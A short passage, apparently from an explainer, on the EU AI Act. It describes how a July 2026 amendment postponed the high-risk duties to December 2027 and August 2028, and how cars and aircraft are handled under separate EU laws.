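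These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and safety components in road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. Even then, most of the Act's high-risk duties will not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the EU regulates through separate laws. The EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts new rules under those laws.
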